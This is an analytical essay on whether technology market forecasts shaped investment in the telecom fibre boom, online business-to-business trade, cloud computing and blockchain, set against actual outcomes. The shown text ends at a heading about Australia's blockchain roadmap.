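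Prices are better evidence of a glut. Lease prices on long-distance routes fell by an average of 70 per cent in two years, according to TeleGeography research cited by the trade publication Light Reading. A year's lease of one standard line between Los Angeles and New York fell from $1.8 million in early 2000 to $200,000. Better equipment would have lowered prices anyway, but hardly by so much so quickly if capacity had been scarce.

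In the trade report *Is Fiber Glut Real?*, the consultancy TeleChoice and its main telecoms client, Williams Communications, maintained that only three American routes had a glut. Channel Futures (2001) described three scenarios modelled by TeleChoice, and in two of them the country used up all its unlit fibre within three years. Williams filed for bankruptcy in April 2002. According to Communications of the ACM, companies laid comparatively little new fibre for most of the following decade, and much of the old fibre was still unlit when installation picked up again in 2011.

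*As fiber optics companies fall, analysts question if glut to blame* (Fordahl, 2002), written after the carrier Global Crossing went bankrupt, quoted analysts who thought the new carriers had failed because they sought growth at any cost. More than 60 telecoms companies had gone bankrupt by the time the Wall Street Journal looked back on the boom in 2002. Odlyzko estimated that companies had spent $150 billion on unnecessary networks in America and $50 billion elsewhere. *Dark fiber* (2017), a blog post, quotes the writer Om Malik's estimate that investors lost $750 billion, which presumably includes falls in share prices as well as spending on cables.

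### Would companies have built the networks anyway?

Some of the building would have happened without the forecasts. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened American telephone markets to new competitors, and *Dark fiber* dates the rush of new local carriers to WorldCom's $14 billion purchase of one of them, MFS, that year. WorldCom acquired UUNET in the same deal. The rush therefore began before WorldCom's press release and well before the Commerce Department's report. But the new law does not explain where the excess was. *'Off-the-Scale' Fiber Glut Rocks Telecom Industry*, a short news summary, describes a glut between cities alongside a shortage of fast local connections. The law let more companies enter the market, but each still had to decide how much traffic to build for.

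Better lasers would also have produced spare capacity without any new cables. If the fibre in the ground at the end of 1997 could carry 100 times as much traffic by the end of 2001, while demand only quadrupled, it would have been enough on most routes. The builders' belief in the forecast led them to spend billions on extra fibre that the new lasers made unnecessary, but it did not cause the spare capacity that came from the lasers themselves.

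Cheap capital is harder to separate from the forecast. Investors were also overpaying for shares in online retailers, to which fibre mattered little, so money would have reached the carriers in any case. But people also cited the forecast to investors as a reason to buy. Jack Grubman, telecoms analyst at the bank Salomon Smith Barney, wrote that shares in companies with bandwidth were good value at any price, since nobody could predict true demand. (Odlyzko's slide dates the remark to April 1988, evidently a misprint for 1998.) The bank that paid Grubman also raised money for telecoms companies.

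Odlyzko points out that British investors overbuilt railways in the 1840s with the help of equally bad forecasts. Promoters employed "traffic takers" to estimate a line's business. One counted the sheep at a country fair, assumed that as many would travel every day of the year, and doubled or trebled the number to allow for development. He concluded that sheep alone would earn the railway a return of 15 per cent. Like the people who quoted UUNET, he extrapolated from an exceptional period. The parallel suggests that if O'Dell had never mentioned 100 days, promoters in the 1990s might have used another figure.

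Fraud contributed too. WorldCom admitted in 2002 that it had falsified its accounts, which had made carrying data look more profitable than it was and probably encouraged its rivals to build. In *Technobubbles* (2005), Odlyzko accepts that fraud helped inflate the boom, but argues that the collapse came from investment based on overestimates that people could have recognised as foolish. The timing supports him, since prices were already falling and carriers were already failing before WorldCom's fraud came to light.

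Executives and analysts certainly used the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. It probably led companies to build larger networks, because it made a rate of building that would otherwise have looked reckless seem too slow. Nobody has measured how much less fibre they would have laid without it.

### Did the cables create the traffic?

Grubman also gave a reason why the forecast might come true: "Capacity actually creates demand in this business." Level 3 made similar plans, expecting demand to triple if it halved its prices each year. If they were right, a false claim about traffic could have become true by attracting investment in cables, which would then have increased traffic.

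For a while in the mid-1990s, something like a self-fulfilling forecast did occur. The sudden growth of 1995 and 1996 caught the industry unprepared, and several veterans told Odlyzko that traffic growth slowed in 1997 partly because there was not enough capacity. Equipment makers did not yet have the technology, and local telephone companies were slow to supply lines. Talk of astronomical growth, which was then still accurate, pushed these suppliers to work harder. Capacity grew very fast in 1997 and 1998, which made claims of astronomical traffic growth easier to believe, although traffic was by then only doubling each year.

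On two academic networks, traffic grew more slowly than capacity when links were expanded. In May 1998 JANET, which serves British universities, doubled the capacity of its link to the United States, and its managers announced that usage had risen briskly because of suppressed demand. In *Growth of the Internet*, Coffman and Odlyzko (2001) checked the daily records and found that traffic had risen by less than a third. The link had gone from nearly 60 per cent full on weekdays to about a third full. The Swiss network SWITCH tripled the capacity of its badly congested transatlantic link in late 1998 and expanded it nearly fivefold during 2000. Odlyzko found a brief spurt in traffic after the first increase and no notable one after the others. From 1996 to early 2001, capacity on the link grew by 165 per cent a year and traffic by a steady 88 per cent.

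University users did not pay for each download, so these cases show the effect of removing congestion, not of lower prices. But cheaper fibre could not make much difference, because long-distance transmission was a small part of the cost of Internet access. At 2002 prices, carrying a broadband customer's data over the backbone cost about $3 a month. Most of the rest of the bill paid for the connection to the customer's home or office, which the glut did not improve.

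The glut left behind some very cheap capacity. According to slides from the University of Minnesota (2005), the carrier 360networks spent $850 million on a transatlantic cable that later sold for $18 million. In mid-2003 the cable's lit capacity alone was more than twice the average Internet traffic across the Atlantic. The economist Randall Morck suggests that such manias may benefit an economy even though investors lose, because companies otherwise invest too little in new technology. However, traffic growth did not speed up. By Odlyzko's estimates, traffic roughly doubled in each year of the boom and again in 2001 and 2002, as companies that had built for 12-fold growth were going bankrupt.

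## Forecasts of online trade between businesses, 1999 to 2005

Industry analysts mostly repeated the claim that Internet traffic doubled every 100 days, but they made their own forecasts of online trade between businesses. This trade, or B2B, is what companies sell to one another, such as steel, chemicals, car parts and office paper. It is much larger than retail trade, so forecasters who expected even a small share of it to move online predicted trillions of dollars in online sales.

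According to Datamation, Gartner forecast in early 2000 that online B2B trade would grow fiftyfold, from $145 billion in 1999 to $7.29 trillion in 2004. The table compares this forecast with those of Gartner's rivals. The other worldwide figures come from eMarketer's *E-Commerce Trade & B2B Exchanges* (2003), a digest of many firms' research. Most of the American figures come from news reports of the time: Redmond Channel Partner's *Forrester* (1998) and InternetNews' *B2B Outlook in 2004*, *Higher Growth Rates Predicted for B2B E-Commerce* and *Study*.

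| Forecaster and date | Trade covered | Starting estimate | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, early 2000 | Worldwide B2B | $145 billion (1999) | $7.29 trillion (2004) |
| Forrester, April 2000 | Worldwide B2B | $604 billion (2000) | $6.34 trillion (2004) |
| AMR Research, 2001 | Worldwide B2B | $371 billion (2000) | $3.35 trillion (2004) |
| Goldman Sachs, May 2000 | Worldwide B2B | $357 billion (2000) | $3.20 trillion (2004) |
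| IDC, April 2001 | Worldwide B2B | $282 billion (2000) | $2.66 trillion (2004) |
| Ovum, 2001 | Worldwide B2B | $218 billion (2000) | $1.40 trillion (2004) |
| Gartner, early 2000 | North American B2B | $91 billion (1999) | $2.84 trillion (2004) |
| Forrester, December 1998 | US B2B | $43 billion (1998) | $1.3 trillion (2003) |
| Forrester, early 2000 | US B2B | – | $2.7 trillion (2004) |
| Boston Consulting Group, December 1999 | US B2B, including private networks | $671 billion (1998) | $2.8 trillion (2003) |
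| Forrester, 1999 | US online retail | $20.2 billion (1999) | $184 billion (2004) |

The highest worldwide forecast for 2004 was five times the lowest. The firms also disagreed on the starting point, since Forrester's estimate for 2000 was nearly three times Ovum's.

### How to build a trillion-dollar forecast

Gartner started from an estimate of all the sales in the world by the economic forecasting firm WEFA. It expected these to reach $105 trillion in 2004 and assumed that 7 per cent would take place online. The total was so large because, as Pinsent Masons reported, Gartner counted goods every time they changed hands. If a mill sells $100 of steel to a parts maker, which sells the finished part to a distributor for $150, which sells it to a car maker for $170, the total is $420 of trade in a part worth $170.

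Gartner could estimate the total from past figures, but it had to guess the share that would move online. If it had guessed 3 per cent instead of 7, the forecast would have been about $3.2 trillion.

Forrester's *eMarketplaces Will Lead US Business eCommerce To $2.7 Trillion In 2004* describes a more detailed method. Forrester modelled 13 supply chains for physical goods, using government and industry figures, and interviewed 80 executives at large companies. More than 90 per cent of firms said they planned to buy and sell on the Internet. Forrester also scored each industry on how well its products and structure suited online marketplaces, websites where many buyers and sellers could trade. It concluded that these marketplaces would handle 53 per cent of online B2B trade by 2004.

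Interviews of this kind are better at showing whether companies will start buying online than how much they will buy. Forrester's later surveys, reported by eMarketer, found that by the end of 2002, 85 per cent of American companies were buying some supplies online, such as office goods, but on average they bought only 10.5 per cent of those supplies that way. So the executives had been roughly right about their plans, and the error was in the curve used to convert those plans into dollar amounts.

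The totals also depended on how each firm defined online trade. Large companies had for years sent one another orders over private computer networks, a system called electronic data interchange (EDI). Boston Consulting Group counted these orders, which made up $579 billion of its $671 billion total for 1998. Gartner counted EDI orders only if they were sent over the Internet. A company that moved its existing orders from a private network to the Internet therefore added to Gartner's total even if its purchases stayed the same.

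The forecasters benefited from publishing large numbers. An E-Commerce Times columnist quoted a market research executive who said "Big numbers get headlines", and another expert who said headlines brought calls from reporters and then from clients. Gartner's announcement of the $7.29 trillion figure also advertised its forthcoming advisory service on online marketplaces. Forrester was selling its own shares to the public in February 2000, according to its *Prospectus* (2000).

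### Who used the numbers

VerticalNet ran 29 websites for particular industries, such as Water Online and Meat and Poultry Online. The opening summary of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (1998), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, quoted a Forrester forecast that online trade between businesses would grow from $17 billion in 1998 to $327 billion in 2002. In the previous nine months, VerticalNet had lost $8.3 million and taken in $1.9 million, mostly from advertising, so the forecast described a business the company hoped to enter. Less than a month after the filing, Forrester published the $1.3 trillion forecast for 2003 and raised its figure for 1998 from $17 billion to $43 billion.

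VerticalNet's largest backers included Internet Capital Group, which held stakes in 36 B2B companies. In September 1999 *Fortune* asked Ken Fox, the group's co-founder, how much of Forrester's $1.3 trillion he wanted, and he replied "Eighty percent". Schonfeld (1999), in *A One-Stock Way to Play The Net*, also explains how Henry Blodget of Merrill Lynch, the bank that had led the group's share issue, set a target price. Blodget assumed that B2B companies, then worth $12 billion, would within four years be worth at least the $250 billion or so at which consumer Internet companies were valued, and he assigned a tenth of that to Internet Capital Group. Schonfeld called the assumption plausible for anyone who accepted the forecast that B2B trade online would be 12 times the size of consumer trade. The shares stood at about $80, and Blodget expected $125 within two years.

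This is closer to a direct link between a forecast and an investment than anything in the fibre boom, although Blodget might have justified the price another way. Private investors also read the forecasts. In *The B2B Brawl*, an investment column about Internet Capital Group, Larson (2000) cited a Forrester figure of $1.5 trillion and added that "numbers like that catch my attention".

According to eMarketer, new marketplaces and software companies were often the main users of these forecasts, because they expected to take a commission on every sale. If marketplaces had handled 53 per cent of the $2.7 trillion of trade that Forrester forecast, a commission of 1 per cent would have brought them $14 billion a year. But buyers and sellers would not pay commissions on that scale, and most surviving marketplaces switched to subscriptions or usage fees. The value of trade then mattered less to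 them, and demand for the forecasts fell. Nine research firms and banks published worldwide forecasts in 2000 and 2001, but only three published new ones in 2002.

Forrester still recommended its numbers to hesitant companies. Its report *The Future Of Europe's Online B2B Trade* (2002) told executives to "recharge B2B business cases with forecast data". A manager who followed this advice would have used the forecast to obtain the spending it predicted.

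### Revisions and results

In March 2001, a year into the stock market crash, Gartner reported that worldwide B2B trade over the Internet had reached $433 billion in 2000. This was more than Gartner had forecast; ClickZ's *B2B E-Commerce* had reported the forecast as $403 billion. IDC's figure for the same year was $282 billion. Gartner was checking its forecast against its own estimate, so the result is weak evidence that the forecast was accurate.

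Gartner then lowered its forecast for 2004 to about $6 trillion but predicted $8.5 trillion for 2005, so it still expected trade to pass the original total, a year late. WEFA had cut its projection of all sales in 2005 by 16 per cent because of the economic downturn. According to Pinsent Masons, Gartner cut its forecast by less because it expected companies short of money to buy online to save costs.

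The US Census Bureau's *E-commerce 2004*, based on surveys of businesses, put electronic B2B sales by manufacturers and wholesalers at $1.60 trillion in 2003 and $1.82 trillion in 2004, including orders over private networks. The fairest comparison is with Boston Consulting Group's forecast of $2.8 trillion for 2003, which also included private networks. The Census figure for 2003 was 57 per cent of that forecast.

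Forrester's and Gartner's forecasts were further off, because they covered only trade over the Internet. Even with private networks included, the 2004 total was only two-thirds of Forrester's $2.7 trillion. Among merchant wholesalers, EDI carried 85 per cent of electronic sales. If that share held across all B2B trade, electronic orders placed without EDI came to about $270 billion, a tenth of Forrester's forecast. Some EDI ran over the Internet and should be added to that figure, but the Bureau found that B2B trade relied "overwhelmingly" on proprietary systems.

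The Bureau's survey left out farming, mining, utilities, construction and the online marketplaces in wholesale trade, but these omissions cannot plausibly explain the gap between its figures and Forrester's forecast. For the forecast to have been right, the omitted businesses would have needed to sell almost $900 billion over the Internet, nearly as much as all manufacturers sold by every electronic means.

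Forrester also overestimated online retail sales, forecasting $184 billion for 2004 when actual sales were $71 billion. Even with the online sales of all the service industries that the Bureau surveyed, including travel agencies, the total was only $130 billion.

### The marketplaces

Investors and companies did build the online marketplaces that forecasters had described. *B2B Benchmark*, a 2001 survey by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton in strategy+business, counted 2,233 announced marketplaces worldwide, 1,802 of which had working websites. Independent companies had founded 92 per cent of these, generally in the hope of a high stock market price.

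strategy+business' *Lessons of the Last Bubble* followed up nearly 2,000 marketplaces from the boom and found that 55 per cent were still active at least two years after September 2002, when the Nasdaq share index reached its lowest point. Most people whom the writers asked had guessed that about 90 per cent of Internet companies had failed.

Staying open was a weak measure of success, however. VerticalNet, for example, survived by becoming a software company. InternetNews' *A B2B Makeover Story* reports that in 2002 it sold the division with its 59 marketplaces for $2.35 million in cash and up to $6.5 million in later payments. Its shares, which had once cost more than $140, were by then worth about 15 cents. An analyst at the Yankee Group, another research firm, said the firm's forecasts for marketplaces had been cautious, "but we weren't cautious enough".

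### Would investors have spent the money anyway?

Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2006), in *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?*, attribute the boom to investors' belief that an Internet company should "get big fast", because the first to win most of a market would keep it. The idea came from academic work on network effects, in which a service becomes more useful as more people join. The business press spread the idea without the economists' qualifications.

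In their model, venture capitalists can see what their rivals fund but not the reasons. Each investor has private evidence about whether a market suits a large, fast-growing company. After several rivals in a row have made large investments, an investor concludes that they must know something, ignores any private evidence to the contrary and invests heavily too. From then on, investors learn nothing from each new investment, because everybody is copying. Only results can break the pattern, and these came slowly. Investors excused losses until after Christmas 1999, when online shops doubled or trebled their revenue but still raised doubts about whether they could make a profit.

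Goldfarb and colleagues tested the strategy of getting big fast on Internet start-ups that had sent business plans to one venture capital firm between 1998 and 2002. Nearly half survived for five years, and those that received venture capital were no more likely to survive than the others. If the strategy had been right, the companies with the money to follow it should have done better.

This is good evidence that the strategy was a mistake for most start-ups, but it does not show that forecasts were unimportant, because Goldfarb and colleagues did not compare investors who relied on forecasts with investors who ignored them. Forecasts also play a part in their account. The research firm Jupiter predicted $2.3 billion of online sales for Christmas 1998, and newspapers repeated the figure. When sales exceeded it, the press treated the season as a success, although the shops were losing money.

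The two explanations are compatible, since losing money to capture a market makes sense only if the market will be large, and the forecasts gave estimates of its size. But a promoter without a forecast could have quoted the sales of a whole industry instead. Datamation's *B2B bonanza or bust* did this when it described a new steel marketplace, citing the steel industry's $700 billion in sales. Investors would therefore probably have put much of the money into marketplaces even without Gartner's or Forrester's forecasts, though perhaps less than they did and at lower share prices.

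### Did the forecasts bring the trade about?

Start-ups, share analysts and investors used the forecasts, but it is less clear whether the forecasts changed what established companies spent. In E-Commerce Times' *Forecasters Fuel Feeding Frenzy on B2B Projections*, Gartner analyst Leah Knight said "valuation envy" had already sped up online trade in chemicals and electronic components, because older companies felt pressure to keep up with online competitors. If so, forecasts could push older companies online by raising the share prices of start-ups. Within six weeks of a meeting in March 2000, 49 consumer goods companies had signed letters of intent to create a joint marketplace, Transora, which eventually raised $238 million. But they may have been reacting to share prices that would have been high without any forecast.

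The spending did little to bring trade up to the forecast level. Companies first had to connect online buying to their own accounting and stock systems, agree on data standards and wait for smaller suppliers to be ready to trade online. Those tasks took years, however much money investors gave the marketplaces.

Too much investment may even have slowed trade. A marketplace needs many buyers and sellers to attract more of either, but Booz Allen Hamilton found 106 marketplaces for transport and logistics alone. Nicholls (2000), in *Study*, reported Boston Consulting Group's view that an industry segment could support only one to three large marketplaces. By encouraging dozens of founders to enter the same industry, the forecasts may have left each marketplace with too little trade to be useful.

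The growth would probably have happened without the forecasts. Manufacturers' electronic sales rose by an average of 7.5 per cent a year between 2000 and 2004. If wholesalers are a guide, most of that growth came through systems that large companies had built before the boom. By 2018, according to the Census Bureau's *Manufacturing, Not Online Shopping, Ranks No. 1 in E-Commerce* (2021), electronic orders made up 67 per cent of manufacturers' sales, or nearly $4 trillion. That is more than Gartner had forecast for all of North America's online trade between businesses in 2004, although the later figure includes private networks and 14 years of inflation. The forecasters were right that most of this trade would become electronic, but they expected companies to change their buying habits far faster than they did.

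## Cloud computing forecasts, 2008 to the present

Cloud computing means renting computing power, storage or software over the Internet from a provider that shares its machines among many customers. Merrill Lynch, Gartner, IDC and Forrester all forecast the size of this market between 2008 and 2011, and their forecasts were much more accurate than those for online trade a decade earlier. Gartner (2020) put worldwide revenue for 2019 at $242.7 billion. In late 2024 it forecast about $723 billion for 2025, partly because companies were renting computers to run AI. The predicted growth occurred, but this could be because people believed the forecasts or because the forecasters had judged the market well.

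### What the forecasters counted

In May 2008 Merrill Lynch published the research note *The Cloud Wars: $100+ billion at stake*. Hamilton (2008) reported in *'Cloud computing' seen as next wave for technology investors* that the bank saw an "addressable market opportunity" of $160 billion, with $95 billion in business software and $65 billion in online advertising. The Microsoft staff blog post *Cloud Computing and Middleware Market Size* repeated the split and gave the date as 2011.

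An addressable market is all the spending that a product could compete for, so Merrill Lynch was not strictly predicting sales. Others still read its estimate as a prediction. In CRM Buyer's *Sizing Up the Cloud*, a marketing manager at the software company SugarCRM replied that "$100 billion could be too low — or way too high". According to The BLN's *Merrill Lynch unveil 'Cloud Dozen'*, the bank later called cloud computing an $8 billion market, a twentieth of its first figure.

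Several early totals for the cloud market included advertising, which inflated them. A business that buys a search advert is not renting a computer, even if the advert runs on the same kind of machines that the search company rents out. Channel Insider's *Cloud Computing Heading for the Stratosphere* (2009) reported Gartner's forecast that the market would grow from $46.4 billion in 2008 to $150.1 billion in 2013, with advertising making up about 60 per cent of it.

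IDC (2008) announced that cloud computing was entering a period of accelerating adoption. It later forecast growth from $17 billion in 2009 to $45 billion in 2013, excluding advertising. The columnist Barney (2010) compared the rival forecasts and called their imprecision "darn near ridiculous".

Forrester's *Sizing the Cloud* (2011), a ten-year forecast, put the total cloud market in 2020 at $241 billion, including clouds that companies run for their own use. Forrester defined the cloud by how customers pay for it, because it found clouds increasingly hard to distinguish from ordinary modern data centres by their technology.

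The table compares these forecasts with estimates that Gartner made during or after the year in question.

| Forecaster and date | What the total included | Forecast | Gartner's later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill Lynch, May 2008 | Business software and advertising | $160 billion (2011) | $111 billion (2012) |
| Gartner, April 2009 | Public cloud services and advertising | $150 billion (2013) | $131 billion (2013) |
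| IDC, by 2010 | IT services without advertising | $45 billion (2013) | About $58 billion (2012), including services such as payroll |
| Forrester, April 2011 | Public and private clouds | $241 billion (2020) | $258 billion (2020), public clouds only |
| Gartner, October 2017 | Public cloud services without advertising | $260 billion (2020) | $258 billion (2020) |

Merrill Lynch's forecast of a $160 billion market in 2011 was about four years early. APMdigest's *Gartner Says Worldwide Public Cloud Services Market to Total $131 Billion* gives growth of 18.5 per cent for 2013, and at that rate the total would have passed $160 billion in 2015. Gartner's *Worldwide Public Cloud Services Market Is Forecast to Reach $204 Billion* (2016) fits that date. The bank also expected $95 billion from business software alone in 2011, but all cloud services other than advertising came to only about $58 billion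 in 2012.

Gartner's forecast was closer. Gartner (2010) delayed the total of roughly $150 billion by a year, from 2013 to 2014. By early 2013 the market needed to grow only 14 per cent in the following year to reach it. Gartner was, if anything, too cautious about the services people now call the cloud. If advertising had kept its 60 per cent share, all other services would have come to $60 billion in 2013, a total they had almost reached by 2012.

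The near-perfect match in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because Gartner (2017) was forecasting three years ahead in a market it had measured for a decade, and the forecast is judged against Gartner's own estimate, as the online trade forecast was. Even so, the cloud computing forecasts were off by a few years or a modest percentage, whereas business-to-business online trade without private networks came to about a tenth of Forrester's forecast.

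### McKinsey's objection

In April 2009 McKinsey presented a sceptical report, *Clearing the air on cloud computing*, at a data centre conference in New York. *When Cloud Computing Doesn't Make Sense* (pbokelly, 2009) quotes a New York Times post saying that McKinsey calculated a unit of computing would cost $366 a month on Amazon's service and $150 in a typical corporate data centre. Data Center Knowledge (2009) reported that McKinsey also warned that hype could lead large companies into a "trough of disillusionment", a phrase from Gartner's Hype Cycle.

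McKinsey advised companies to make better use of their existing servers. Companies were using about 10 per cent of their servers' capacity, and McKinsey thought they could reach 35 per cent by running several systems on each server.

Critics attacked McKinsey's method. CloudPundit's *McKinsey on cloud computing* (2009) objected that data centre costs vary greatly with size, and that McKinsey had treated Amazon as the whole cloud and assumed a 10 per cent saving on staff. In Perspectives' *McKinsey Speculates that Cloud Computing May Be More Expensive than Internal IT*, the Amazon engineer James Hamilton pointed out that McKinsey's example of a client cutting its IT staff only from 1,704 to 1,448 included people who looked after desktop computers and telephones, whom a move to the cloud would not affect.

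James Hamilton also gave reasons why a large provider should be cheaper. Staff were the biggest cost in a company's own data centre, but less than a tenth of the cost of a well-run service at very large scale. For every watt that reached a server, the average data centre lost another watt to cooling and power distribution, while Amazon lost less than half a watt. Hamilton was defending his employer's product, but his figures are easier to check than those for McKinsey's unnamed client.

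The writer Nicholas Carr took a middle view in Rough Type's *The big company and the cloud*. He expected prices to fall as providers grew, making the cloud worthwhile for one group of companies after another, with the biggest last. The comparison in McKinsey's paper may have been roughly right for some large companies at 2009 prices, but it was a poor guide to the following decade. Early growth among smaller customers did not contradict the paper, which conceded that clouds "already make sense for many small and medium-size businesses", as quoted in iTnews' *Cloud computing too costly for enterprise*.

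### Cloud First and G-Cloud

The US government adopted a "Cloud First" rule in December 2010. Kundra (2010), in *25 Point Implementation Plan to Reform Federal Information Technology Management*, told agencies to choose a cloud service for new systems whenever a secure, reliable and cost-effective one existed. Each agency had three months to name three services to move, a year to move the first and 18 months to move the others.

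Kundra, the government's chief information officer, supported the rule with examples and did not cite a market forecast. One agency had halved the cost of its email, saving about $15 million over five years. Another had built a system for a car scrappage scheme, expecting 250,000 transactions. The system received about 690,000 and was overwhelmed within three days of the first dealers registering. If the agency had rented computers, it could have added more to meet the demand.

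Two months later, Kundra (2011) used numbers from consultancies and analysts in *Federal Cloud Computing Strategy*. He identified $20 billion of the government's $80 billion IT budget as a potential target for the cloud, based on agencies' own estimates. He also said that the cloud would cut spending on data centres by about 30 per cent, and a footnote credits "Gartner IT Key Metrics Data 2009, Bloomberg, McKinsey analysis". Data centres took about 30 per cent of the IT budget, so the saving would be roughly $7 billion a year. The strategy does not show the calculation, and McKinsey had argued two years earlier that large organisations would pay more than double in the cloud. Kundra also cited IDC's forecast that the world's digital data would grow tenfold in five years, but only as background in his conclusion.

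Kundra published the rule before the 30 per cent figure, so the figure may have justified a decision he had already made. However, officials could have seen the figure earlier.

In Britain, the government linked its cloud plans to a savings estimate it had already made. HM Treasury's *Operational Efficiency Programme* (2009) expected the public sector to save £3.2 billion a year on IT. Holway (2009), an industry analyst who had advised the review at an early stage with a colleague, lists its proposals in a piece also titled *Operational Efficiency Programme*. They were better management information, benchmarking of costs and tighter control of projects. Nine months later, the government's IT strategy described its planned shared cloud, the G-Cloud, as "a key enabler" of the same £3.2 billion, according to Digital Health's *Cloudy outlook on government ICT* (2010).

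The UK government's *Government Cloud Strategy* (2011) adopted a "public cloud first" policy and credited the United States with pioneering the idea. It criticised duplicated systems and machines that in some cases ran at less than 10 per cent of capacity. Government Business' *£340m savings revealed from G-Cloud* reported an official estimate that G-Cloud would cost £4.93 million and save £340 million. Out-Law News (2014) quoted a blog post in which the programme's director reported average savings of about 50 per cent. He was describing his own programme, and the buyers studied had chosen to use it.

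US federal agencies moved to the cloud slowly. E-Commerce Times (2011) quoted an executive at the research firm Input who thought it would be "a long, long while" before annual spending reached $20 billion. Input forecast $1.44 billion for 2015. The Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2014), which audits federal spending for Congress, found that seven agencies had raised their cloud spending from $307 million to $529 million in two years, but the cloud's share of their IT budgets rose by only 1 percentage point. FedTech (2019) cited an estimate of $6.5 billion in cloud contracts across the government in the 2018 fiscal year, about a third of Kundra's target. Nextgov's *GAO* (2019) reported that about 11 per cent of planned IT investments at 16 agencies used the cloud. GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2019) found that agencies did not track savings consistently, so nobody can check the promised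 30 per cent saving.

Federal contracts worth $6.5 billion equal 3 to 4 per cent of Gartner's forecast of worldwide spending on cloud services in 2018, excluding advertising. Cloud First therefore cannot directly explain much of the market's growth. It may have reassured other buyers, and Britain followed the American example.

### How belief could have made the cloud cheaper

According to Microsoft's *The Economics of the Cloud*, large providers have lower costs because they pay less to run each server, their customers are busy at different times, and many customers can share one copy of the software.

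For example, suppose a firm needs 100 servers in its busiest hour but only 10 on average. A server costs $2,000 a year, so the firm pays $200,000 a year to run its own. A provider could do the work for ten such firms. Their busy hours differ, so it would need only 300 servers, which cost $600,000. It would also need a team of engineers to automate the work, at $1 million a year, which brings the total to $1.6 million, or $160,000 per customer. With a hundred customers, a smaller share are busy at once, so 2,000 servers are enough. These cost $4 million, the team still costs $1 million, and the cost per customer falls to $50,000.

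If the provider charges $60,000 from the start, it loses $1 million a year with ten customers and makes $1 million a year with a hundred. Its decision to charge that little depends on whether it expects the other ninety customers. A trusted forecast of a large market could lead it to set the low price, which would attract the customers and help make the forecast true.

Buyers' beliefs could help in the same way. A manager who expects the cloud to prevail will train staff for it and choose software that runs on it, which makes the next move cheaper. Before moving 120,000 users to a cloud service, the US Department of Agriculture checked 700 programs that relied on email and had to rewrite only four. Kundra expected government purchases to lower costs for everyone by "increasing market size".

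These mechanisms are plausible, but that doesn't show that a forecast mattered. A provider might equally have expected the other ninety customers because its first ten were pleased and kept ordering more.

### A simpler explanation

Amazon began renting out storage in March 2006 and computing by the hour that August, about two years before Merrill Lynch's note, so the forecasts published from 2008 to 2011 cannot have caused that launch. Amazon already had experience of large data centres and its own reasons to make them cheap, because it ran the computers behind a shop that attracted more than 615 million visitors in 2007, according to Stanford University's *Amazon Enters the Cloud Computing Business* (2008).

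The forecasts could still have influenced what followed. Amazon kept lowering its cloud prices, and counted its March 2014 cut as the 42nd. Growing scale probably allowed some of these cuts, and cheaper hardware, which also helped companies with their own data centres, allowed others. The dates alone cannot show how much of Amazon's growth in scale was due to forecasts.

Some early customers switched to the cloud to save money or time. In 2008 the US Army wanted a new system for tracking potential recruits at one of its centres. Upgrading the old one would have cost from $500,000 to more than $1 million, while a trial of rented software cost as little as $54,000. The Defense Information Systems Agency built a cloud for the armed forces that provided a new server in 24 hours instead of three to six weeks. Kundra chose these cases to promote the cloud, so they are not typical, but both came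 before his rule. The Army's choice would have made sense even if the market had stayed small, as long as the supplier stayed in business. A hospital choosing software from Gartner's Leaders, or an investor buying shares in VerticalNet, depended much more on what other people would do.

Cloud computing grew despite sceptical forecasts, but this is weak evidence that forecasts have no effect. McKinsey's was one sceptical paper against many optimistic ones, and its advice to wait was only for large companies. Growth rates are slightly better evidence, because growth did not visibly speed up after the burst of forecasts. Gartner's total, including advertising, grew by about 18 per cent in both 2013 and 2017, compared with the 21 per cent that Gartner gave for 2009. However, forecasts could have kept up a rate that would otherwise have fallen.

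The cloud forecasts look mainly like good guesses about the direction of the market. Governments used analysts' savings estimates, and Cloud First probably led agencies to spend somewhat more, though not enough to noticeably change the world total. If the forecasts did contribute to adoption, they probably did so by persuading some providers to build sooner, which would have brought cheaper services a year or two earlier. The best evidence for this would be internal plans from 2008 to 2011 showing that a provider sized a new data centre by Gartner's or Forrester's totals rather than by incoming orders.

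## Blockchain forecasts and government plans

The cloud forecasts of 2008 to 2011 were off by a few years at most, but blockchain forecasts missed by far more. A blockchain is a record of transactions shared by many computers, which add each new batch, or block, only when most of them agree that it is valid. Each block contains a mathematical fingerprint of the previous one, so the other computers can detect any change to an old entry.

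Bitcoin, a digital currency, made blockchain famous. Consultancies then argued that banks, shipping lines, farmers and tax offices would adopt it too, because it would let organisations that did not trust one another keep shared records without putting anyone in charge of them.

### What the trillions counted

Gartner first published its best-known blockchain forecast in 2017. Gartner (2019) repeated that the "business value" added by blockchain would reach slightly more than $176 billion by 2025 and exceed $3.1 trillion by 2030. The 2019 press release did not define business value, which usually means the extra revenue and savings that companies get from a technology. The value would have to grow by about 77 per cent a year between 2025 and 2030 to match the forecast.

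Nobody invoices for business value, so it can't be added up from providers' accounts the way cloud revenue can. If a wine exporter replaces paper certificates with a blockchain and saves a clerk's time, most of the saving may come from giving up paper.

In *Time for Trust* (2020), the consultancy PwC estimated that blockchain could add $1.76 trillion to world GDP by 2030, more than half of it from tracking products. This is lower than Gartner's number, but the two aren't directly comparable because Gartner estimated business value. A company that uses a blockchain to win customers from a competitor gains business value without necessarily adding to GDP.

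The World Economic Forum's figure came from a survey of 816 executives and technology experts for *Deep Shift* (2015). The Forum asked them when they expected certain milestones, one of which was 10 per cent of world GDP being "stored on blockchain technology". Their average answer was 2027, and 58 per cent expected it by 2025. People later quoted this as the Forum's own prediction. World GDP is a year's output, which cannot be stored, so the sensible reading is that blockchains would hold assets worth a tenth of that amount.

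Gartner was less confident about the near future. It headlined the 2019 release that repeated the $3.1 trillion forecast with a warning that 90 per cent of the blockchain platforms companies had already installed would need replacing by 2021. Both claims can be true, since early versions of a valuable technology are often poor, but the warning gave readers a reason to wait, when the forecast alone would have made them hurry. That October, Gartner (2019) said that most companies' blockchain projects were "stuck in experimentation mode" and that the technology might not transform business until at least 2028. On that timetable, most of the $3.1 trillion would have had to appear in about two years.

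### Australia's Roadmap

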